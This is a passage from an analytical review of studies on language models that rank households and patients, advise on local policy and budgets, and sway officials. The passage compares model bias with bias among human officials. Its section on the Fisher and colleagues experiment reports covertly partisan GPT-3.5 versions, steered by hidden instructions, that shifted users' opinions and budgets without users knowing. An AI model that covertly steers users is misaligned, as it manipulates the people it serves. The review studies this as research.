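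The researchers measured the full rankings with Borda scores, a method from voting theory. The top patient of 15 gets 14 points, the next gets 13, and the last gets none, so the average is 7. When the prompt included all the facts, women scored higher than men in all three models. The gap was about 0.2 points for Claude and GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini.

The paper concludes that all three models ranked women and Asian patients higher when the medical facts were missing. Its results table contradicts this for Gemini, whose average score fell from 7.64 to 6.99 for women and from 8.25 to 5.96 for Asian patients.

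The study compared different real patients, so a gap between groups could come from legitimate differences, such as time on the waiting list or distance from the donor. It had no human ranking as a baseline, so it can't show amplification either.

It does provide some evidence on the effect of stating a rule. In a separate test, the models judged whether 25 pairings of a kidney and a patient were medically suitable. When the prompt included the criteria, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 84% for Gemini, and from 78% to 80% for Claude. But Claude also became much stricter, and the share of suitable pairings it recognised fell from 94% to 50%. An agency that adds its local rule to a prompt should therefore check which kinds of error change, as well as the overall accuracy.

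*AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the Canadian hospital network UHN, reports a more favourable result for liver transplants. Researchers there used several AI agents to simulate a selection committee, and the agents accurately identified patients likely to benefit. Such predictions can be checked against later medical records, but there is no comparable way to check a judgment about which of two homeless families deserved to go first.

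### Larger and newer models

Neither St. Louis study had a large model rank the real households, but other experiments suggest that large models would be more stable. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 choices between two invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and repeated the set 60 times. The eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went against their own usual choices in between 0.2% and 6% of answers.

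Among people who faced the same choices, 17% of answers went against the majority. That figure measures disagreement between people, so it doesn't mean that individuals were less consistent than the models. The patients had only three characteristics, while a VI-SPDAT form has dozens of answers.

Consistent answers could still conflict with human values. People tended to favour the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. When a model gives the same answer nearly every time, an official may also not realise that reasonable people disagree about the case.

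Newer models can still be sensitive to how an office sets up the question. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and three other recent models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for person A and a slightly lower chance for person B. The researchers then added a sentence contrasting the two, such as one stating that A was male and B was female, and measured how far the model moved towards B. The model could see its earlier answer in one version of the test and received the whole case afresh in the other.

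The experiment tested eight characteristics, including sex, low income and minority background, with 20 runs for each model and version. In 16 of the 32 combinations of model and characteristic, the size or direction of the shift differed significantly between the two versions. In 11 of those 16, the model moved further towards B when it could see its earlier answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly did the opposite. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with significant differences for only two characteristics.

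An official who adds facts to a conversation one at a time might therefore get different priorities from a colleague who submits the same facts all at once, even if both use the same model.

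## Experiments on recommending policies and budgets for particular places

To test for context blindness, researchers can compare how a model's advice changes from one place to another with how a standard, such as local experts' advice, changes. If the advice is a number, such as the share of a housing budget to spend on rent vouchers, the test comes down to a subtraction:

response error = (model's advice for place B − model's advice for place A) − (standard's advice for B − standard's advice for A)

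Suppose local experts would spend 40% of the budget on vouchers in a city with many empty flats, and 10% in a city with almost none. A model that suggests 40% for the first city and 35% for the second has a response error of +25 points, because its suggestion falls by 5 points when it should fall by 30. A model that suggests 60% and 30% has a response error of zero, even though its suggestions are 20 points too high in both cities. Its fixed preference for vouchers is a fault, but it isn't context blindness.

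A full test would also change only the city's name, to rule out the model reacting to a stereotype. No study described here runs the full test, but several run part of it.

### Homelessness policy in four cities

Le Coz and colleagues used local experts as their standard. They built 170 scenarios: 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and 10 not tied to any city. Each scenario presents a dilemma for a homelessness charity and four possible policies. In one, Barcelona has €24 million of EU recovery money, and the charity must recommend 92 container homes, permanent flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a community land trust that keeps the local gardens.

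The researchers wrote a first Barcelona scenario by hand with local experts. GPT-4.1 wrote the others, which the researchers and experts reviewed. Each policy has labels from the capability approach, a theory by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum in which policies are judged by what people are able to do and be. The labels include "bodily health", "affiliation" (living with and belonging among others) and "practical reason" (planning one's own life).

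Six models, from the small Granite 3.1 to GPT-4.1, chose the best policy in each scenario and ranked all four policies. For Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, two experts per city ranked the policies in 10 of their city's scenarios. No experts ranked the Macau scenarios, so these can only show how much the models agree with one another.

| | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Same first choice: the two experts | Rank correlation: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Rank correlation: the two experts |
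|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

With four options, chance alone would give 25% agreement on the first choice. Across the three cities, GPT-4.1 matched an expert's first choice in 31 of 60 comparisons, about twice as many as expected by chance. The experts matched each other in 12 of 30, so the model agreed with local experts about as often as they agreed with each other.

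In South Bend, the two experts agreed on only 2 of the 10 scenarios. The highest possible average agreement with them was therefore 60%, which would require matching both experts on those two scenarios and one expert on each of the other eight. GPT-4.1's 50% was close to this maximum.

GPT-4.1 did less well in Johannesburg when the full rankings were compared. The two experts there agreed with each other more than those in the other cities did, with a correlation of 0.50, but GPT-4.1's average correlation with them was only 0.28. The model may have missed something that both experts knew about the city, though ten scenarios and two experts provide only weak evidence of this.

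Le Coz and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with one expert from each city on the 10 general scenarios. The model matched the South Bend expert's first choice in six scenarios, the Barcelona expert's in four and the Johannesburg expert's in two. The researchers hypothesize that American material may be over-represented in the training text. However, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 17% probability of a gap as wide as the one between South Bend and Johannesburg if the model were equally likely to match both experts. One expert's personal philosophy could also explain the gap, since the three experts agreed with one another only 33% of the time.

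### Did the advice respond to the place?

These percentages don't measure whether the models responded to local facts. Each city had its own dilemmas and policies, and the researchers didn't repeat any scenario with a different vacancy rate or budget. A model could match half of the experts' choices by picking generally sensible policies.

The closest thing to a direct test covered only Johannesburg. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that named the city and asked the model to consider the location. The first choices of four models (all but the two GPT models) then moved closer to those of the main Johannesburg expert, even in the local scenarios, which already described the city. An agency could easily try adding such a sentence. But each set had only ten scenarios, so each scenario counts for 10 percentage points, and the models were compared with only one expert.

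The models agreed with one another more than GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts. Apart from Granite, they chose the same policy about 70% to 80% of the time. A city that consulted several models might therefore get much the same advice from each, including the same mistakes. The models' full rankings varied more, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.65.

The way the researchers made the scenarios also limits what the test can detect. A language model selected the local facts in most of them. If GPT-4.1 has no information that landlords in one district refuse voucher holders, it will leave this out of the scenario, and the test can't reveal the gap. The researchers argue that having GPT-4.1 write the policies and then choose among them isn't circular, because writing and choosing are different tasks. That is fair, but it doesn't address the missing facts. All the scenarios are in English, including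 those for Barcelona and Macau. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, a 2026 paper, has a similar limit. It tests models on English-language reports from the UK and US, and warns that its findings may not hold where policy-making works differently.

### Physical safety or belonging

The experts' first choices often aimed to support practical reason and affiliation, through skills training, participation in decisions or peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life and health from immediate threats. For example, for people living in their cars in South Bend, an expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 chose a supervised car park.

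Le Coz and colleagues suggest, based on this preference, that models may show "context-blind rigidity". They say that the experts, by contrast, adapted their choices to local problems such as the exclusion of ethnic groups in South Africa and of religious minorities in South Bend. But their comparison of preferences pools all the scenarios, so it shows a difference in priorities, not in how those priorities change from place to place. GPT-4.1 might have the same preference everywhere, like the model in the voucher example that overspends by the same amount everywhere, and the experts' emphasis on belonging could be just as constant.

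The researchers also used a simulation to compare the effects of the policies. It models homeless people in Barcelona as 80 software agents over two simulated months. Each agent has 14 needs, such as food, shelter and friendship, and each need has a satisfaction level from 0 to 1 that falls over time. Every simulated hour, the agent chooses an action, such as going to a reception centre, based on a table of how much each action satisfies each need.

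To simulate a policy, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the policy's description and change numbers in that table. They then compared ten runs with the policy against ten without it, for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the Barcelona expert disagreed. The table shows the change in average satisfaction, with GPT-4.1's policy first and the expert's second.

| | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
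|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | +0.019, −0.004 | +0.032, +0.026 | +0.021, −0.036 | +0.037, +0.027 |
| Scenario 3 | +0.012, +0.011 | +0.031, +0.030 | +0.012, +0.009 | +0.036, +0.035 |
| Scenario 5 | +0.014, +0.002 | +0.031, +0.029 | +0.014, −0.016 | +0.038, +0.033 |

GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better in every cell, but this is very weak evidence about how they would work in Barcelona. DeepSeek-R1 set the effects of each policy, and its instructions required at least two to four changes to the table, typically of 0.01 to 0.03, so every policy had some effect but could not have a large one.

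The kind of policy the experts tended to prefer also has little effect in the simulation. At the start, none of the 11 actions does anything for the need called "family", and the instructions capped any increase from zero at 0.02, so a programme that reunited people with their relatives could have almost no effect. Even with no policy, the simulated homeless people have 96% of their safety needs and 94% of their self-esteem needs met, which seems implausible for people sleeping on the street.

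### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

A model's budget can also be compared with existing spending. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 headings and 72 sub-categories. The prompt gave the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany) and the country's main problems. For Spain, these included youth unemployment, a housing crisis and an ageing population. For Germany, they included ageing, the integration of more than two million refugees and the cost of the energy transition. Each model answered six times per country, producing 48 budgets in total.

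The researchers compared the models' budgets with approximate European spending shares, based on data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from the EU's statistics office. The models gave pensions an average of 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with a reference share of 40% to 45%. They gave housing more than four times its reference share and employment twice its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the budgets reflect public debate, in which housing gets far more attention than pensions.

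Part of this gap arises because the models had to divide the money among all 12 headings, including education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures leave out. The five headings in both lists took about 60% of the models' budgets but about 87% of the reference budget. A model that matched the reference proportions within those five would therefore still have seemed to underfund pensions.

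It is fairer to compare only how the money is divided among the five. The last two columns below show these shares, using the midpoint of each reference range. The models' pension and housing figures are for Spain.

| | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of the five | Reference, share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 40–45% | 26% | 49% |
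| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 8–10% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% | 15% | 2% |

Health and families no longer appear underfunded. The pension share is still too low, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.8. The excess for housing grows from about four times the reference to about six, and for employment from two times to three. The models therefore still shift money from pensions to housing and employment.

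Whether that shift is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. Governments may not be spending as they should, and a model asked for a fresh plan might reasonably put more into addressing a housing crisis mentioned in the prompt. But the advice is useless as a budget for Spain to adopt. Spain spends about 12.6% of GDP on pensions, according to the paper. Giving pensions 15.3% of a social budget worth 26% of GDP would leave them with about 4% of GDP, a cut of more than two-thirds in payments that people have already earned. The prompt described an ageing population but did not mention these commitments.

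The paper also reports test statistics that are too large for the number of budgets in the experiment. It gives a Mann-Whitney U of 555 for the difference between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions. This test compares every value in one set with every value in the other and counts how often the first is higher. Six runs per model give only 36 comparisons, so U can't exceed 36. The researchers must have pooled the five pension sub-categories, which gives up to 30 values per model and a maximum U of 900. But parts of one budget aren't independent evidence, because a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. The tests across all four models have the same fault. With 24 budgets per country, their statistic, H, can't exceed 23, but the paper reports values of up to 49.5.

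The largest difference, in pensions, would remain statistically significant under a correct test. Claude allocated between 24% and 26% to pensions in all six of its Spanish budgets. GPT-4o allocated an average of 7.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.35 points, so none of its budgets can have come close to Claude's. If the two models behaved the same way, the results from six runs of each would not overlap at all only about 0.2% of the time. The smaller differences, in headings such as justice and migration, need a new analysis.

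### Did the budgets change between countries?

The paper concludes that only Claude adapted much to the country. Claude's pension share fell from 25.6% in Spain to 19.7% in Germany, while its health share rose from 22.4% to 25.7%. GPT-4o's pension share hardly changed (7.9% and 8.0%). DeepSeek's pension share fell from 16.4% to 13.7%, but its runs for Spain alone ranged from 12% to 20%.

It is impossible to tell whether Claude's change was an improvement, because the researchers used roughly the same European reference for both countries and had no standard for how a German budget should differ from a Spanish one. Both prompts mentioned ageing, and nothing in them clearly implies that Germany should spend a smaller share on pensions. If the two countries' budgets should be similar, GPT-4o was right not to change its answer.

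Migration is a clearer case, because only the German prompt mentioned two million refugees. As expected, the models' average share for migration and integration was higher for Germany (3.5%) than for Spain (2.1%). Both shares are small, but the German one is two-thirds larger, which does not fit well with the paper's summary that the models' social policy does not depend on the national context.

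Some of the budgets also varied between runs. DeepSeek allocated between 7% and 24% of Spain's budget to health care, or about $27 billion to $94 billion. An official who asked only once might mistake a result of random sampling for a careful assessment of Spain's needs.

### Transport votes in Chicago and Houston

Unlike the Spanish and German study, *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) has a separate standard for each city. In it, language models voted in imaginary referendums on how to fund buses. The 27 packages combined a fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers, each set at a low, medium or high level. A separate model instance represented each of Chicago's 77 community areas and Houston's 88 neighbourhood groups. The prompt included travel times and costs from a conventional transport model fitted to each city.

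That transport model also calculated which package would give travellers the greatest total benefit. The researchers did not give the language models this result and used it as a benchmark. They ran only GPT-4o in both cities, and in each city the same package won all ten rounds.

| | Fare | Sales tax | Driver fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, GPT-4o's choice | $0.75 | 1% | $0.50 |
| Chicago, benchmark | $0.75 | 1.5% | $0.50 |
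| Houston, GPT-4o's choice | $0.75 | 0.5% | $1.00 |
| Houston, benchmark | $0.75 | 1.5% | $1.00 |

GPT-4o's advice clearly changed with the city. Its response error on the driver fee is zero, because both its choice and the benchmark rose by 50 cents. On the sales tax, GPT-4o's choice fell by half a percentage point while the benchmark stayed at 1.5%, so it responded to something that did not affect the benchmark. This error had little effect on total benefit as measured by the transport model. GPT-4o's choices achieved 97% of the possible improvement from the worst package to the best in Chicago, and 96% in Houston.

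Yan and colleagues suggest that the lower tax in Houston may reflect an implicit awareness of local politics. It could equally reflect a stereotype about Texans. The city's name and its travel figures changed together, so the study doesn't show which one affected the vote. Running the Houston figures under Chicago's name would separate the two effects. The researchers also didn't compare the results with real voters. Only about 4% of trips in Houston are by public transport, so a referendum there might well reject the highest driver fee. The ten unanimous rounds add little evidence, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which made the model's output largely the same each time.

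Giving the model more information about an area did not always make its votes more specific to that area. In Chicago, the researchers also ran a version that gave each instance data on its area's income, spending and use of transit. With these data, GPT-4o's average first-choice driver fee rose from $0.51 to $0.72. Without them, instances for areas with many poor households had tended to prefer a lower sales tax. The paper says that the data reinforced this tendency, but its coefficients (−0.033 without the data, and an adjustment of +0.035 with them) almost cancel out. With the data, nearly every area's first choice had the same 1% tax.

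Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded differently to the same data. Its average driver fee barely changed, and its winning packages shifted further towards the lowest tax. Two agencies that gave the same local facts to different models could therefore find that the advice they receive shifts in different directions.

### Finding places in crisis reports

Researchers can check the answers to some local questions on a map, such as which places a crisis report refers to. Aid agencies need this information, and older software often gets it wrong. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find the place names in a report and match each one to a location.

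In the first step, the language models largely removed a regional gap in how often place names were missed. One widely used older program missed 28% of place names in Asia and 25% in Africa, but only 6% in Europe. GPT-5 missed 1% or 2% everywhere. It did this partly by marking more words as places, including some that weren't, but a human reviewer can delete a false match more easily than notice that a village is missing. A newer conventional program, which the researchers had trained further on such reports, came close, missing 3% to 9% on each continent.

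For the second step, the researchers gave a language model a searchable database of place names and compared it with an older rule-based system on 969 names. An answer counted as wrong if it was more than 161 km (100 miles) from the right place.

| Share of places located wrongly | Rule-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34% | 25% |
| Asia | 43% | 24% |
| Americas | 44% | 6% |
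| Europe | 58% | 0% |
| Low-income countries | 30% | 25% |
| High-income countries | 65% | 7% |

The language model made fewer errors everywhere. It could use the rest of the report to interpret a name, whereas the rule-based system matched "central Mediterranean" to Davao in the Philippines, apparently because the database lists "central" as another name for that city.

The effect on fairness is more complicated than the paper suggests. It reports that the widest gap between income groups fell by about half, from 35 points to 18, but that measure ignores which group did worst. The rule-based system did worst in high-income countries, while the language model did worst in low-income ones. The gap between continents didn't shrink (24 points before and 25 after). The biggest improvements were in Europe and high-income countries, though the European figures are uncertain because fewer than 2%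 of the place names were there. An agency working in Africa would still be better off with the language model, which made about a quarter fewer errors there.

This task gave the model advantages that most policy questions don't offer, since it could look up the local facts and each place name had a right answer.

### Reacting to the name of a place

A place name may affect a model's answer even when the place has nothing to do with the task. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 open-ended requests unrelated to geography, such as writing a metaphor about time. They added a user's location from a list of 193 countries and counted how often the answer mentioned it. Llama 3.1 mentioned the country in 0.04% of answers when the prompt included no location, and in 31.7% when the location was in both a user profile and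 the background instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 16.0% with a profile and 3.8% with background instructions alone.

Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to as much as 2.9%, and some answers treated Unknown as a real place. A local reference in a metaphor is harmless, and users often want local answers, but the finding undermines an easy test for context blindness, which is to count local references. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, a 2025 study of career advice for ten African countries, credits Llama with greater sensitivity to context partly because it included local company names and government initiatives. Such names can help a job-seeker, but a model can insert them without changing the substance of its advice.

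Other tests ask models to choose between places. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, published in 2026, gave 100 forced choices to ten models from 2024 or earlier, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. GPT-3.5 named a region or person in 95 cases, for a bias score of 9.5 out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5. But the score counts how often a model makes a choice, regardless of which region it picks, so a model that always chose at random would get the maximum of 10. Many prompts also required a one-word answer, so the score partly measures how closely a model follows instructions.

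A better design separates a region's name from the facts associated with it. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and one from the Global South. They tested all 2,560 pairings of 32 northern and 80 southern countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the Global South, while two small models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North.

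The researchers then took national income into account. The three large models strongly favoured people from low-income countries, but showed little or no preference for the Global South when both countries had the same income. They were mostly responding to income, which bears on need, although a country's average income is a crude guide to whether a particular researcher can afford an article. The small models favoured the Global North regardless of income. In a pilot with only one request at a time, every model approved every request, so these preferences appeared only under scarcity.

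Such preferences may also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences in several contexts of use, such as a school or Reddit. It found that models grouped countries differently in different contexts, and that no grouping reliably followed language, region or political alliances. A ministry therefore can't assume that a model that treated countries evenly in a published test will do so in the ministry's own software.

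### Facts the model lacks and facts it passes over

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, distinguished between missing facts and facts the models neglected. They used a much simpler task, recommending restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, and sent nearly a million requests to five models using 320 invented user profiles.

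When the models relied on what they had learned in training, 31% of the restaurants they named did not exist. The rate was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews. Newer models did better, with the rate falling from 35% for GPT-4o mini to 24% for GPT-6 Luna. Letting GPT-6 Luna search the web significantly reduced the rate in only two of the five cities.

The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and asked for ten. The models almost stopped inventing restaurants, but on average a model never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on a list for any of the 320 profiles. If it had chosen at random, every restaurant would almost certainly have appeared at least once. The share never chosen was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews, even though the models had a list for every neighbourhood.

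Some of this selection may be good advice, since the restaurants a model passes over may be worse. But the models also used information about the user in questionable ways. Even when every prompt stated the same generous budget, the places they recommended to users with the highest incomes cost about $13 more per transaction than those they recommended to users with the lowest.

Public services involve more complicated local facts than restaurants do, and the limited evidence suggests that models handle them poorly. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, a 2026 study that compared models with professional judgement, found that the models had more trouble with the rules of particular jurisdictions than with complex analysis. Its expert panel had only five members. Web search may not fill these gaps if it favours distant sources. *Web search in Latin America*, from November 2026, found that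 language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

If a housing office asks a model to suggest support services for a family, including a verified directory in the prompt will probably stop the model from inventing charities. The office should still track which real charities the model never suggests, because a small charity with no website could lose its referrals without anyone intending it.

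## Officials' own biases and how people use a model's advice

Without a language model, an official still has to read the files, and may also be biased. Defenders of these tools rightly stress this comparison. If officials approve one group 6 percentage points less often than another, replacing them with a model that has a 3-point gap would be an improvement. But in many offices the model advises an official instead of replacing one, so the result also depends on how the official uses the advice.

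### Officials treat the same request differently

Researchers can run an identity-swap test on officials as well as on models. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 local offices across the United States, mostly school districts, libraries and sheriffs. They asked each office a simple question, such as when it was open or what documents were needed to enrol a child in school. They signed half of the emails with names typical of white men (Jake Mueller and Greg Walsh) and half with names typical of Black men (DeShawn Jackson and Tyrone Washington).

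The offices answered almost 72% of the emails with white names and nearly 4 percentage points fewer of those with Black names. Replies to Black names were also less likely to have a friendly tone. The gap was widest among sheriffs' offices, but libraries and school districts had one too. The researchers sent a second round of emails that stated the sender's occupation, to check whether staff were reacting to race or to assumed social class. The results suggest that hostility towards Black people was an important cause of the gap.

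Ignoring an email is less serious than refusing a benefit, though people who can't get basic information may never apply. The gap doesn't appear in every service. In a similar experiment, US public housing officials answered Black and white applicants equally often but were 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name. An agency therefore can't assume that its own staff have the bias researchers measured elsewhere.

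### Asylum judges in the same court

Differences between officials can be much larger than differences between groups. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) compares US immigration judges over the six years to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, grant rates ranged from 92.4% to 2.6%.

These are the extremes in each court, and the figures aren't adjusted for the kinds of cases each judge heard. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a judge's rate also depends on applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether they are in detention. Differences in caseload probably explain some of a 90-point range, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it. The range also isn't evidence of bias between groups because,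 as with the strict and lenient officials in the earlier example, it produces a gap between groups only if one group's cases go to the stricter judges more often.

The grant rate has also changed sharply over time. Judges granted asylum in more than 50% of cases early in the Biden administration, 32% at its end and 5.5% in June 2026. New judges explain only part of the fall. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters became stricter, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. A model that granted asylum in 30% of cases would be stricter than the judges of 2021 but more lenient than those of 2026. Anyone who claims that a model is fairer than the officials it replaces therefore needs to specify which officials and which period they mean.

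Some of the variation between officials is worth keeping. Pokharel describes how *Discretionary Trees* fitted short decision rules to the choices of St. Louis homelessness caseworkers, then studied the cases where the caseworkers departed from the rules. These departures were systematic and brought significantly larger benefits than random ones.

Officials' bias can also be reduced without a model. Thomann, James and Deruelle (2025), in *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination*, reviewed 53 studies and found three types of intervention that reliably work, including outreach to clients. The right comparison for a new model may be a better-run office instead of the current one.

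### Comparing a model with officials on the same cases

To find out whether a model is less biased than officials, a researcher would have to give both the same files, change only the person's group, and compare how much the model's and the officials' decisions shift. The experiments described so far do only part of this. Gao and colleagues compared models with real employers, but the two had different applications and different decisions to make. *Street-Level AI* used the same cases for both, but it didn't compare how models and people treated different races or sexes.

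One obstacle is the number of decisions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the requirement is roughly:

decisions per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates. If officials approve 72% of one group and 68% of the other, the researcher needs about 2,050 decisions per group to show that the gap exists. To show that the officials' gap is wider than a model's gap of 2 points, the researcher needs about 8,200 per group, even if the model's gap is known exactly. A national asylum or benefits agency makes enough decisions for such a test, but a small council does not.

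### Dividing a budget with a partisan model

An agency might keep its officials and give them a biased model as an adviser. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias passes into people's decisions in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They first posted the study in 2024 and published it at a language technology conference in July 2025.

The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the liberal and conservative versions partisan. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model but not that it might be biased. They could exchange up to 20 messages with it and sent about five on average.

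In the first experiment, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), before and after discussing them with the model. The conservative model had the clearest effect on topics that liberals usually support. Among both Democrats and Republicans, it roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion compared with the neutral model. The liberal model had no extra effect on those topics, perhaps because the neutral model also moved people to the left. Overall, five of the eight comparisons with the neutral model were statistically significant.

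In the second experiment, the same people acted as mayor and divided leftover city funds among four areas of government. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the change in each area's share, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, for people whose model had politics opposite to their own.

| | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
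|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (+2.6 to +7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (+1.7 to +5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (+0.8 to +5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (+3.0 to +8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to +0.7) |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the other party's priorities after a short conversation. These figures compare each person's first and last budgets, so they include any change a neutral model would also have caused. Fisher and colleagues also compared the shifts with those in the neutral group, and found that four of the eight were significant at the 5% level and two more were borderline.

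About 54% of the people with a partisan model noticed that it was biased, but noticing made no detectable difference to how far it swayed them. The models' arguments may help explain this. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques, but they stressed different considerations. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. This difference in emphasis could give people a slanted view of the choice even if they checked every sentence and found nothing false.

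Fisher and colleagues report that knowing more about AI gave participants some protection, but the evidence is thin, and they themselves treat the result as a hypothesis to test. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the only clear result was among Democrats on conservative topics. The analysis is also hard to interpret because the researchers describe adding knowledge to their statistical model as a control variable. That would show whether more knowledgeable participants ended up more liberal or more conservative on average, not whether the language model's bias swayed them less in either direction.

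Real officials might be harder to sway, since they know their budgets and have to defend them. The model was also old, and its instructions made it more partisan than an agency's model should be. But the four models that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán tested showed a slant without any political prompting, shifting money from pensions to housing and employment. The experiment suggests that an official who discusses a draft budget with such a model could be swayed in the same direction.

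### A risk score can change the goal

Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked 458 lay people recruited online to choose which households should get transitional housing. A conventional statistical model trained on St. Louis records supplied the risk predictions. *Street-Level AI* later repeated the experiment with language models in place of the people.

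The participants did three tasks:

1. They guessed households' risk from short descriptions. Half of them first saw examples with the statistical model's answers.
2. They chose between households in ten pairs. Half saw only the descriptions, and half also saw the predicted risks.
3. They chose between households using only the predicted risks. Some had instructions about whom to favour, but 179 had none.

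In the third task, 90% of those 179 people followed a consistent principle. Ninety-four usually chose the household likely to do best with the housing, and 67 usually chose the one most at risk without it. Among people who followed either principle, 65% of those who had seen predictions before the third task favoured the household likely to do best, compared with 34% of those who had not. The researchers had assigned the earlier tasks at random, so seeing the predictions must have caused most of this difference.

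The predictions also made each person's choices more consistent, but moved the two types of people in opposite directions. In the second task, Kube and colleagues counted how many of each person's ten choices favoured the household likely to do best. The two types averaged 4.1 and 4.4 with descriptions alone, but 6.8 and 2.7 with predictions. Two caseworkers who seem to agree might therefore start to disagree when their agency gives them a risk score.

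A more precise score could have a larger effect on who gets housing. Kube and colleagues drew households at random from the real records and checked how often the two principles would pick different households. The principles conflicted in 1.5% of choices between two households when the score had three levels of risk, and in 63.1% of choices among five households when it gave exact probabilities.

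Even an accurate and unbiased score could lead St. Louis staff away from the city's rule of helping the most vulnerable first, by drawing their attention to who is likely to succeed. However, the study's participants were mostly white men with no casework training, and Kube and colleagues call for repeating it with real caseworkers. An agency could reduce the risk by stating its rule next to the score.

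### Reviewing biased hiring recommendations

Organisations often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they don't reject applicants without human review. It describes *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study in which Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct racial bias.

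In one experiment, 528 people from the US screened CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all four similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two men from one group and one from the other.

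The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control the level of bias. They based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. In the extreme versions, the system recommended everyone from one group and no one from the other. The results below are for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white men | How often people chose two white men |
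|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias for white men | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias against white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants passed on almost all of the moderate bias and corrected only about a tenth of the extreme bias. They had shown no racial preference without advice, so the biased system created a racial gap. But they didn't exaggerate the system's preference.

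Since every shortlist included at least one man from each group, the 90% figure means that about 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others were chosen. It is easy to misread as the white candidates' chance of success. Under moderate bias for white men, the selection rates were about 88% and 63%, a gap of 25 points that is still far larger than the one in the emails to public offices.

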